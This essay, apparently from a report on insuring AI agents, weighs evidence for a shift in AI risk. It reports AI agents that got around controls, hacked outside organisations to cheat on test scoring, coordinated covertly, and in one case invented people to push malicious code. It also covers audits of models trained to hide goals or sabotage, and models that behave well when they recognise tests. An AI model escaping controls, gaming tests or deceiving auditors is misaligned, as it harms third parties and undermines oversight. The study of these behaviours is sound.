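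This is the best example of a high premium that proved right even though insurers had few losses to base it on. But the study appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected an accident. The risk loading in the premiums also makes it hard to infer how often the insurers expected accidents. Better evidence of their skill is that they inspect every reactor they insure, and that their surcharges correlate with safety ratings by other bodies, including one rating that is usually private.

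Cyber insurance is the closest of these precedents to a fault in a shared AI model, because one piece of malicious or defective software can hit thousands of customers at once. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet they paid out only 32.4 percent of that year's premiums in claims, less than in previous years. Trout concludes that they had priced the risk fairly well, but he also treats a figure below 40 percent as a sign of overpricing, so they may have charged too much. They had also excluded or capped coverage for many of the worst losses.

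### What separated the good warnings from the bad one

Trout's explanation is that insurers cope with "known unknowns", dangers they recognize but can't measure precisely, but fail with "unknown unknowns", which they haven't considered. He puts nuclear accidents and major cyberattacks in the first group, and the scale of the September 11 attacks and the side effects of COVID-19 in the second. This fits his cases, but the grouping depends on what insurers have considered as much as on the danger itself. COVID-19 was a known unknown to life insurers and an unknown unknown to companies that covered restaurants. An underwriter can't list the dangers she hasn't considered, but she can ask colleagues in other lines of business what worries them.

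The hurricane forecast fits less well. Hurricanes were a familiar hazard, and modelers had more than a century of landfall records, yet the forecast was much too high. Trout might not count this as a failure, because he judges insurers largely by whether premiums exceed claims. By that standard, an insurer that overcharges for a shift does well. But customers and regulators need to know whether the price was fair, and they can't tell that from profits alone.

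The more successful insurers mostly estimated how bad a danger could be over a long period, using evidence from outside their recent claims, such as reactor inspections or the history of epidemics. RMS tried to forecast how much worse a familiar danger would get in a particular five-year period, which requires much more knowledge. It had good evidence that warm seas bring more hurricanes, but much weaker evidence that more hurricanes would reach land. RMS assigned most of the predicted increase to Florida, though Elsner's research suggested that storms would move north towards the Carolinas. No hurricane hit Florida in those five years.

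RMS held its first panel weeks after Hurricane Katrina, when insurers were most willing to believe that the risk had changed. An estimate made just after an extreme event is likely to be too high, because the next few years will probably be closer to normal whether or not the risk has changed. Terrorism insurers were likewise slow to act until the 2001 attacks, then acted quickly.

A specific forecast can still be wrong. RMS's forecast gave a mechanism, a period and a size, so it met much of the five-part test for a shift claim. But RMS did not say in advance how many quiet seasons would lead it to lower its estimate. Agreeing on a number in 2006 would have made the argument between Pielke and Muir-Wood much shorter.

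These few cases can't show how often warnings of a shift come true. People study September 11 and Hurricane Andrew because they happened, and most failed warnings leave no record. The RMS hurricane forecast is an exception because the company published its figures and its critics tracked the results. A count of successes and failures also doesn't settle how cautious to be, since an overcharged customer loses part of a premium, while an insurer that undercharges may go bankrupt and leave claims unpaid.

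The comparison with AI also raises a problem for both sides. When the hurricane forecast looked doubtful, insurers could return to an average based on more than a hundred years of storms. An insurer of AI agents has no such average to return to if it gives up its forecast of a shift, and a sceptic who wants it to charge for "normal" losses has to explain where that figure comes from.

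## What evidence would count against a shift in AI risk?

An insurer of AI agents has no long-run average to rely on, so it needs other ways to tell whether the risk is changing. It can test whether forecasts based on one model hold for the next, look for breaks in the incident record, study near misses, test agents under the conditions that are supposed to trigger the shift, or look inside the models. A result counts against a shift only if it was less likely with a shift than without one. We can compare these five methods by considering a fair observer who initially gives a shift a 20 percent chance.

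### Forecasts for the next model

Jones and colleagues forecast a model's rare failures from a small test of the same model. To look for a shift, an insurer could fit the tail on one generation of models and use it to forecast the next generation's failures. If nothing has changed, the forecasts should be too low about as often as they are within a single model, which was 34 percent of the time in the main experiment. If each generation's tail is worse than the last one's, the forecasts should be too low much more often, say 80 percent of the time.

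A forecast that isn't too low is then 3.3 times as likely without a shift as with one, so it lowers the observer's probability of a shift from 20 to 7 percent, while a forecast that is too low raises it to 37 percent. Ten forecasts about ten kinds of failure in one new model shouldn't get ten times the weight of one forecast, because a single change in training can push all ten errors the same way. Counting each generation once is safer. Even then, three generations in a row without an underestimate would lower the probability below 1 percent, if the errors in different generations are independent.

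Accurate forecasts are strong evidence against a gradual shift and much weaker evidence against a sudden one. A model just short of a dangerous threshold may fail no more often than its predecessor, so each safe generation rules out only one of the places where the threshold could have been.

Forecasts can also be too low for reasons other than a shift. Williams and colleagues, for example, attributed most of their error on calculator hacking to flaws in simulation. Before treating an underestimate as a sign of a shift, an insurer needs to know how often the method underestimates risk when nothing has changed.

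### Breaks in the record of incidents

Statisticians use change-point tests to look for a date when the process behind a series of events seems to have changed. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Point Processes* (2025) explains that the basic idea is to compare the events after a given date with those that would have occurred without a change. Nobody can observe the second series, so statisticians have to estimate it.

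The expected number of AI incidents depends on how much people use the systems. If a shift occurs, incidents per task, or their average cost, should jump soon after agents gain an ability or lose a human supervisor. Without a shift, incidents should grow only as fast as use.

Suppose agents cause 20 incidents in a million tasks while clerks approve their payments, and some people expect the rate to double once the clerks stop. If the next million tasks, done without approval, also produce 20 incidents, the Poisson comparison used for hurricanes favors "no change" over "doubled" by a factor of about 460, and an observer can drop the doubling hypothesis. If there are only 100,000 tasks and two incidents, the factor is less than 2, and the observer's probability of a doubling falls only from 20 percent to 12 percent.

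Changes in severity are harder to detect. If 1 incident in 100 used to cost more than $100,000 and that share has tripled, the next 20 incidents still have a 54 percent chance of including no such loss, compared with 82 percent if nothing has changed. Finding none lowers the observer's probability of a shift only from 20 percent to about 14 percent. A change-point test can therefore provide good evidence about common, small incidents but little about the rare, large ones that worry the underwriter.

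If the tests are independent, an analyst who tests 20 possible dates for a shift, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each, has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one break that isn't there. If the underwriter has named the trigger in advance, the analyst needs to test only one date.

The public record of AI incidents is a poor basis for these tests. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a database of press reports about self-driving cars with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing them. The two monthly series were barely correlated (0.12). The same change-point method found five breaks in the compulsory reports and three in the press reports, and only two of the dates matched. If the compulsory reports are right, the press reports missed three of the five real breaks and showed one that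 did not happen.

California also records how many miles the cars drive. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents reported in the press hardly changed. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the fall was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues warn that people who see only the counts may mistake wider use of AI for greater danger.

A study of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) found a break that was not visible in the raw counts. Reported incidents surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and the spread of the tools, the researchers dated the change to March 2022. The adjusted risk then stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. This result held under a range of statistical settings. However, nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated use from the popularity of eight software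 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Popularity among programmers may be a bad guide to how many people commit fraud with the software.

### Near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a program in 1979 to learn from reactor events that could have led to an accident but didn't. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the method. For an event such as a power cut, analysts calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. For a broken component, they calculate how much the fault raised that probability while it lasted. An event or fault counts as a precursor if the result is above a threshold, usually one in a million.

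In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply, shut down automatically, and started its emergency diesel generators. The NRC estimated a 4 in a million chance that such an event would lead to core damage. According to Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, plants filed 165 event reports that year. Analysts initially screened out 141 and studied the other 24, nine of which were accident precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no plant had described in an event report.

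Regulators can use these precursors to learn about the risk of a meltdown before one happens. If reactors were becoming more dangerous, precursors should become more frequent or come closer to disaster. Hunter counted 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the program began, and found no upward trend. With 74 events, a standard comparison of the first five years with the last five would detect a doubling of the rate about 83 percent of the time and a 50 percent increase about 40 percent of the time. Finding no trend therefore lowers the observer's probability of a doubling from 20 percent to about 4 percent, but lowers the probability of a 50 percent increase only from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

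The most serious events are too rare to test for a trend. Two of the 74 precursors had a probability of core damage of at least 1 in 10,000, and they account for about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74. Hunter reports no trend in this group either, but a test with two events could hardly have found one. The report concludes that oversight remains effective, but the data support this much better for ordinary precursors than for the ones that carry most of the risk. A single event can also outweigh decades of small ones. According to an older NRC report, the faults found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002 were the last to reach 1 in 1,000, which is as much risk as a thousand precursors at the threshold.

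An insurer could treat forged invoices in the same way. Suppose an agent obeys a forged invoice and tries to pay out $1 million. A clerk catches nine in ten such payments, and the bank reverses four in five of those the clerk misses, so each attempt has a 2 percent chance of becoming a loss. If 1,000 companies report 50 attempts a year between them, the insurer should expect one $1 million loss a year among them, so q is 0.1 percent.

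At that rate, a year without a claim is weak evidence, because it would happen 37 percent of the time anyway. A year without an attempt would be so unlikely that it would practically rule out this route to a loss at that rate. This reasoning works only if companies notice and report the attempts and the attempts are independent. One forgery that reaches every customer on the same afternoon could overwhelm the clerks and the bank together, and the 2 percent would no longer apply.

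The NRC calculates its probabilities from a model of each plant's safety systems. An analyst grading the AI incidents of 2026 would have to guess many of the probabilities. Precursor analysis also covers only the paths to disaster that analysts have thought of, and a shift that gives no warning would produce no precursors to count.

### Tests that create the trigger

If a shift needs a trigger, testers can supply it in a copy of the real system, as the underwriter's hired attackers did when they planted 1,000 forged invoices. Some agents should pay the invoices if the shift claim is right, and none should if it is wrong. But the agents might also pay none because the attackers failed to find a weakness that existed, so the value of a clean result depends on how likely the test was to find one.

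Assume that the test never raises a false alarm. Then

probability of a fault after a clean test = prior × (1 − power) ÷ (1 − prior × power)

The observer expects 20 of 100 systems like this one to have a hidden fault. A test with 80 percent power catches 16 of them, leaving 4 faulty systems among the 84 that pass, or 4.8 percent. A test with 20 percent power catches 4, leaving 16 among the 96 that pass, or 16.7 percent. Both tests produce the same clean report, so if a customer shows it to an insurer without giving the test's power, the insurer can't tell how much to lower the premium.

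The underwriter with the forged invoices had promised to lower her estimate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent after a clean result. According to the formula, she was assuming a power of about 90 percent. That assumption favors the customer, so the underwriter should ask for evidence of it.

False alarms have little effect on how much a pass lowers the probability of a fault. If the 80 percent test wrongly flags one sound system in ten, a pass still lowers that probability to 5.3 percent. But a failure no longer proves that there is a fault, and only raises the probability to 67 percent.

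### Measuring power with planted faults

The simplest way to measure an audit's power is to plant a fault, keep it secret from the auditors and count how often they find it. Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process instead of doing what its developers wanted, and also trained it to conceal this. Teams of human auditors who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

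Success by three of four teams suggests a power of 75 percent, but four teams is a very small sample. Even if the true power were only 25 percent, at least three of four teams would succeed about 5 percent of the time. The exercise also involved only one fault, and people can't repeat it once they know the answer.

Anthropic later gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden goal in only 13 percent of attempts and tended to fixate on an early guess. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. The researchers had used the same model while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on an unfamiliar one. Another agent, which searches for bad behavior in general, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a human had to read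 the many suspicious conversations it collected.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the exercise to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They planted 14 faults, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each fault by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

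| Audit | Faults found | A clean result lowers 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams, one hidden goal | 75% (3 of 4) | 5.9% |
| Single AI agent, same goal | 13% | 17.9% |
| Many AI agents, same goal | 42% | 12.7% |
| AI investigator, 56 models, chat only | 35.5% | 13.9% |
| AI investigator, 56 models, best tool | 58.0% | 9.5% |
| AI investigator, hardest group of models, average of all tools | 22.2% | 16.3% |

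The easiest group of models averaged 51.3 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 faults, so the difference came from how the researchers had trained the models. Nobody knows which group a naturally occurring fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find because narrow training leaves recognizable traces in a model.

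Power also varies widely between faults, which an average doesn't show. With chat alone, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. In one group of models, it found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16. Repeating an audit therefore helps less than it seems to. If an audit always finds the same half of all faults and always misses the rest, ten clean audits provide no more evidence than one.

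A fault with a narrow trigger is especially easy to miss. One planted fault made models praise the work of Anthropic's researchers but treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it by chatting with the models. With a tool that made the models write the user's side of a conversation, it found the fault in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models invented users who worked at Anthropic.

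*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic applies to its new models. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two benign ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, although the AI agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Catching three out of three is compatible with any detection rate above about 37 percent, and at 37 percent a clean audit lowers the prior probability from 20 percent to only 13.6 percent.

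The saboteur models were not trained to hide what they did, and one wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. They mostly behaved normally outside Anthropic's work and some other coding tasks, so Treutlein and colleagues conclude that they would be hard to distinguish from benign models without tests drawn from the kind of work on which they behave differently. An insurer assessing how agents handle payments would therefore need to test them on payment tasks.

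### Looking inside the model

Some shift claims predict that a mechanism exists inside a model before the model does any harm. If the claim is that agents confuse text in an invoice with instructions from their users, a researcher may be able to find that confusion in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working. If the claim is wrong, the activations should distinguish the two. Such evidence is valuable because researchers don't have to wait for a loss, or even for bad behavior.

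Internal tools are still unreliable. Anthropic found that they and a tool for searching the training data were essential to uncovering the hidden goal in the 2025 exercise. In the larger study by Sheshadri and colleagues, internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models. They made almost no difference on models that had the same training against confession but were first trained on example conversations, and they slightly reduced success on the models with the toughest training against confession.

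The investigator sometimes had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, and an internal tool showed activity related to the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

If an internal inspection has 46.9 percent power, finding nothing lowers the observer's estimate from 20 percent to about 12 percent. A positive finding could change the estimate much more, but it needs to be checked against behavior, because models often admitted to faults they did not have when researchers adjusted their activations to make them more honest.

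### A system that recognizes tests

The hardest case for a tester is a system that behaves well because it recognizes the test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 leading models judged whether conversations came from tests or from real use, across 13 benchmarks. They scored above 0.75 on AUROC, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation.

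Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models and found that all of them also represent the difference internally. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognized a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one. Counting explicit remarks can therefore badly understate how often a model recognizes tests. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

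Recognizing a test and acting differently because of it are separate abilities, and the evidence about the second is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mention a test refuse more requests and get higher safety scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing mentions of a test changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on their answers.

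Suppose a faulty model recognizes 75 percent of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. A test that would otherwise have 80 percent power then has 80 × 0.25 = 20 percent, and a clean result lowers the observer's probability that the model is faulty from 20 percent to 16.7 percent, instead of to 4.8 percent. If the model recognizes every test, the power is zero and a clean result leaves the probability at 20 percent.

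A model that would misbehave but can't perfectly distinguish tests from real use has to behave well in some real work to avoid exposure. If it distinguishes them with an AUROC of 0.75, and its scores for tests and real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model that behaves well in 99 percent of tests would also do so in about 91 percent of real conversations. Conventional tests give much less protection than this suggests, because a model such as GPT-5.2 recognizes almost all of them.

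The claim that a model behaves well only in tests it can recognize is testable. If it is true, misbehavior should increase as tests become more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing agent real instructions, tools and code to work with. Their measure of how closely the audits resembled real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but the rate at which models cheated on tasks did not change significantly. This is evidence against the claim for this kind of cheating, but only modest evidence, because many of the audits were presumably still recognizable.

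Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on a model trained to behave differently in tests. The experimenters adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If an auditor does this to an unfamiliar model and sees no new misbehavior, that is some evidence against a shift, but its strength depends on how often the method works on models deliberately trained to recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides one such model, trained to recognize tests without mentioning them.

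Near misses and claims also remain useful, because they come from real use.

The idea becomes untestable in practice if its defender adds the assumptions that the model recognizes every test anyone can build, behaves well in all its current work, is waiting for an opportunity no company has yet given it, and leaves no trace that current tools can find. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves the related result that no finite set of behavioral tests can determine whether a model that recognizes tests is aligned with its developers' intentions. The theorem leaves open whether test results can lower the estimated probability of a hidden fault, and it does not cover evidence from inside the model.

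Each added condition also makes the idea less probable to begin with. Suppose the observer's 20 percent consists of 5 percent for a perfectly hidden fault and 15 percent for faults that a test would find 80 percent of the time. A clean test lowers the total to 9.1 percent, though the share for the perfectly hidden fault rises slightly, to 5.7 percent. Further clean tests can never bring the total below 5.9 percent. This minimum will be higher for an insurer that can only send prompts to the model than for the developer, who can also search the training data and the internal activations. It depends on the observer's initial 5 percent, and neither the underwriter nor the sceptic can use clean tests to defend a different starting number.

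## Do the AI incidents of 2026 count as evidence of a shift?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Over the following months, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acknowledged other cases in which agents had acted against real organizations without permission. The incidents are good evidence that AI can fail in a way missing from insurers' claims files, but much weaker evidence that losses will be larger, because hardly anyone has reported a loss.

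### What the agents did

OpenAI's agents were taking a test in which they had to exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. The agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet and found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board. Of the tasks they discussed there during the attack, 93 percent were among those 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored so that they could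 cheat.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems in six of them, affecting three organizations in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, and they mostly assumed the companies they found were part of the exercise. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta described a similar mistake by the same firm, after which a Meta model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Google also traced its cases to misconfigured tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

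AISI deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

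Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, although Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found. That month, the research firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 of them probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and that some returned to it after the researchers moved the experiment to a copy. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

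### What reached the loss record

In late August, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* noted that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had caused no reported damage. The table shows what each case added to the record.

| Case | What the agents reached or did | Known harm or cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Some internal datasets and credentials | Rebuilt servers, new credentials and outside investigators, at an unpublished cost |
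| OpenAI, over 100 other organizations | Bypassed access controls and altered some websites | Clean-up of some public pages |
| Anthropic, first organization | Credentials and several hundred rows of a live database | No reported damage |
| Anthropic, second organization | Credentials of a security company, after malicious code ran on 15 systems | No reported damage |
| Anthropic, third organization | One application connected to the internet | No reported damage |
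| Meta | Changes to an unnamed company's internal systems | Meta has not said what changed |
| AISI | Attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code | AISI found no real-world harm |

Incidents with "no reported damage" can still cost money. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes work that someone had to pay for. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, notes that the victim's cyber policy may cover such work, so a break-in that destroys nothing can still lead to an insurance claim. A less forgiving victim might also have sued. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

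Ordinary AI failures and AI-assisted crimes have cost far more. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the company's live databases and their backups in nine seconds, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) attributes the deletion to an access token with too many permissions. It also cites a $25.6 million deepfake fraud at Arup, an engineering firm, and $893 million of AI-enabled fraud that the FBI recorded in a single year. According to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ sigortası gündemde*, the insurance broker Aon found that about 300 AI-related legal cases involved many kinds of policy, including copyright and directors' liability. At Hugging Face, the agents harmed an outsider that no person had chosen, whereas a person chose the victims of the frauds and the PocketOS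 agent harmed the company it was working for.

The loss record may also be missing cases. The two organizations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Fakti.bg's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence* quotes the head of North American cyber claims at the insurer AXA XL as saying that after a breach "we may never know for sure" whether AI was involved. In the one public claim of severe damage, a security consultant said on television that AI agents had stolen an unnamed customer's data and encrypted all its files within 14 minutes. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* cautions that nobody has independently verified his account. Even if it is true, encrypting files for ransom suggests that criminals sent the agents, so the attack would be an ordinary crime committed with better tools.

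### Reading the incidents as a shift

An insurer that used its 2025 claims to estimate how often agents attack outsiders on their own initiative would probably have arrived at zero. That estimate would have come from a short record of less capable models, when customers had only begun to give agents long tasks. On this reading, the incidents bear out the regime-change objection, since the loss record looked reassuring because it described earlier systems.

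The best evidence for this is that specialists made the same mistake. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. It found behavior "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". AISI had far more information than an insurer would, but it still misjudged the newer models because of its experience with the older ones.

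The number of organizations that OpenAI notified should also worry an insurer. Most of those cases seem to have been minor, but more than 100 came from one developer's systems, so they would have been a common shock if they had been expensive.

### Reading them as a correctable fault

Sceptics can answer that nearly all these agents were in tests, without the protections that customers get. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. It also estimated that its current monitoring, which was not running on the test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. Its newest model stopped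 after identifying its target as real, while the oldest carried on. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases, but newer models should behave better than older ones if the technology is correctable.

The events were less well contained than this suggests. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, OpenAI staff had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, but Anthropic found it only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had already been going on for three days.

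The agents in the OpenAI case broke through working controls, so misconfiguration doesn't explain it. The PocketOS agent did have too many permissions, and the agents in Anthropic's tests had an internet connection that nobody had meant to give them. But misconfiguration is a weak reason for an insurer to dismiss these incidents, because its customers make configuration mistakes too, and those mistakes may cost more when an agent can do more with them.

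A hundredfold reduction may not be enough either. If customers set agents 100 times as many tasks of this kind as OpenAI's testers do, the number of attacks would be about the same. This comparison may overstate the risk, since customers seldom ask agents to solve impossible hacking problems, but some will give an agent a difficult goal and leave it running overnight.

### What each side had predicted

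METR had described some of the same behavior in May 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, URIBurner's summary of METR's findings, reports cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, and deception in about 25 of 44 incidents of misaligned behavior. Anyone who had read this would have been less surprised when agents cheated in July, though cheating on a test is very different from breaking into another company.

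Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that "the industry has been forecasting". At the time, it did not know whose AI agents were responsible and supposed that an attacker had picked a model to evade safety rules. The attack actually came from a test that went wrong, so forecasts of criminals using AI agents deserve little credit for predicting it.

Barnett and colleagues, who are among the sceptics, predicted in November 2025 a stage in which AI systems sometimes resist control but developers can still see and correct the problem. The July breach fits that description fairly well, except that OpenAI took a long time to see the problem. It also fits the view of Yudkowsky and Soares that training gives AI systems drives their developers did not intend. But Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get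 a passing score. Both theories allow for such an event, and neither side had said how probable it was, so the breach does little to favor one theory over the other.

The two sides should expect different trends in the number of unauthorized actions per million tasks. If the fault is correctable, the rate should fall as developers add monitoring and fix their tests, even as models improve. If each generation of models finds new ways around its controls, the rate should stay level or rise. The Trajectory Labs case shows that at least one firm was still running agents against a live site three months after the Hugging Face breach, but a single experiment that ordered agents never to stop is weak evidence about the rate.

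Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, insurance experts warned that agentic AI attacks could make cyber insurance claims more frequent (Snape, *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*, July 24, 2026). Nobody can check that forecast until it has a figure and a date.

### A new kind of failure

There is a strong case that the kind of failure has changed. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Meta, Google and AISI have since added cases involving models from several developers, so a quirk of one company's training probably doesn't explain the incidents. AISI says they point to "a shift in the risk landscape", meaning that harm may come from agents in research settings as well as from people who misuse public models.

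How new the failure is depends on whom an insurer covers. For a company that suffers a break-in, stolen credentials are a familiar problem whoever took them. This supports the insurer QBE's view that AI is "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". But a company that runs agents faces a new source of liability, because its agents might attack a third party.

Nobody knows yet how common this failure is. Anthropic found 1 affected run in about 23,500, and AISI found 1 in 12, a rate almost 2,000 times as high. AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins and deliberately allowed internet access, so neither figure measures the rate in ordinary use.

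The disclosures also don't show when the change happened. They cluster in July and August partly because OpenAI's announcement led others to search their files. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a security firm's list of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 percent of the incidents had a full explanation of the cause. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Counts will therefore keep rising for a while even if agents behave no worse.

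### Little evidence of larger losses

Some people have inferred a risk of larger losses directly from the new kind of failure. In an August 7 letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued that the same gaps in testing could let a future model compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems. That is possible, and the incidents show how such a loss could happen, but they don't show how likely it is or how large it would be.

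The absence of reported damage is weak evidence against a shift. In the Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta cases, agents got into the systems of five organizations. Suppose one hypothesis is that 5 percent of such break-ins cost more than $1 million, and another is that 30 percent do. If the five cases are independent and none cost that much, the result has a 77 percent chance under the first hypothesis and a 17 percent chance under the second, a likelihood ratio of 4.6 in favor of the first. An observer who had given the second hypothesis a 20 percent chance should lower it to about 5 percent.

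But four of the five break-ins happened in tests with the same outside firm, and in all five the agents were trying to pass a test and had no reason to destroy anything. If the five count as a single trial, the ratio is only 1.4 and the probability falls to 16 percent. Near misses could provide more evidence about severity, but an analyst would have to estimate how often a maintainer or a security team would fail to stop a similar attempt. AISI says that the margin was narrow in several of its cases.

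In the worked example, the underwriter now has grounds to charge for a risk she had left out, which is that a customer's agent breaks into another company. If this happens to one customer in 1,000 each year, and the clean-up and settlement cost $200,000, the expected loss rises by $200 per policy. Both figures are guesses that she can revise as companies publish more. The incidents don't support adding $10,000 for a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss, because nobody has reported a loss of that size from such a case, and the tests don't show how often customers would suffer one.

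## What may an insurer charge when the probabilities are unknown?

An underwriter worried about the $1 million loss in the worked example may only be able to give a range for q, its yearly probability. Economists have proposed rules for this situation, but they can produce very different premiums, mainly because they differ in which probabilities they require an insurer to consider.

### Known and unknown odds

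In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for situations where people can calculate the odds or measure them from many similar cases. A champagne maker, for example, can treat burst bottles as an ordinary cost because the proportion that burst hardly varies. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so unlike any others that there are no similar cases to count. A kitchen fire is a risk in Knight's sense, while a shift in how AI agents cause losses is closer to an uncertainty.

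Some theorists reject the distinction because a person can always turn a hunch into a number by deciding what odds she would accept in a bet. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that is hard to reconcile with this view. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A player names a color, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins $100 if it matches.

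Many people don't care which color they bet on, but prefer to draw from the first urn either way. Preferring it when betting on red implies that they think the second urn's chance of red is below 50 percent, and preferring it when betting on black implies the same about black. But those two chances must add up to 100 percent, so no single probability explains the choices. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) report in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* that many later experiments confirmed the pattern.

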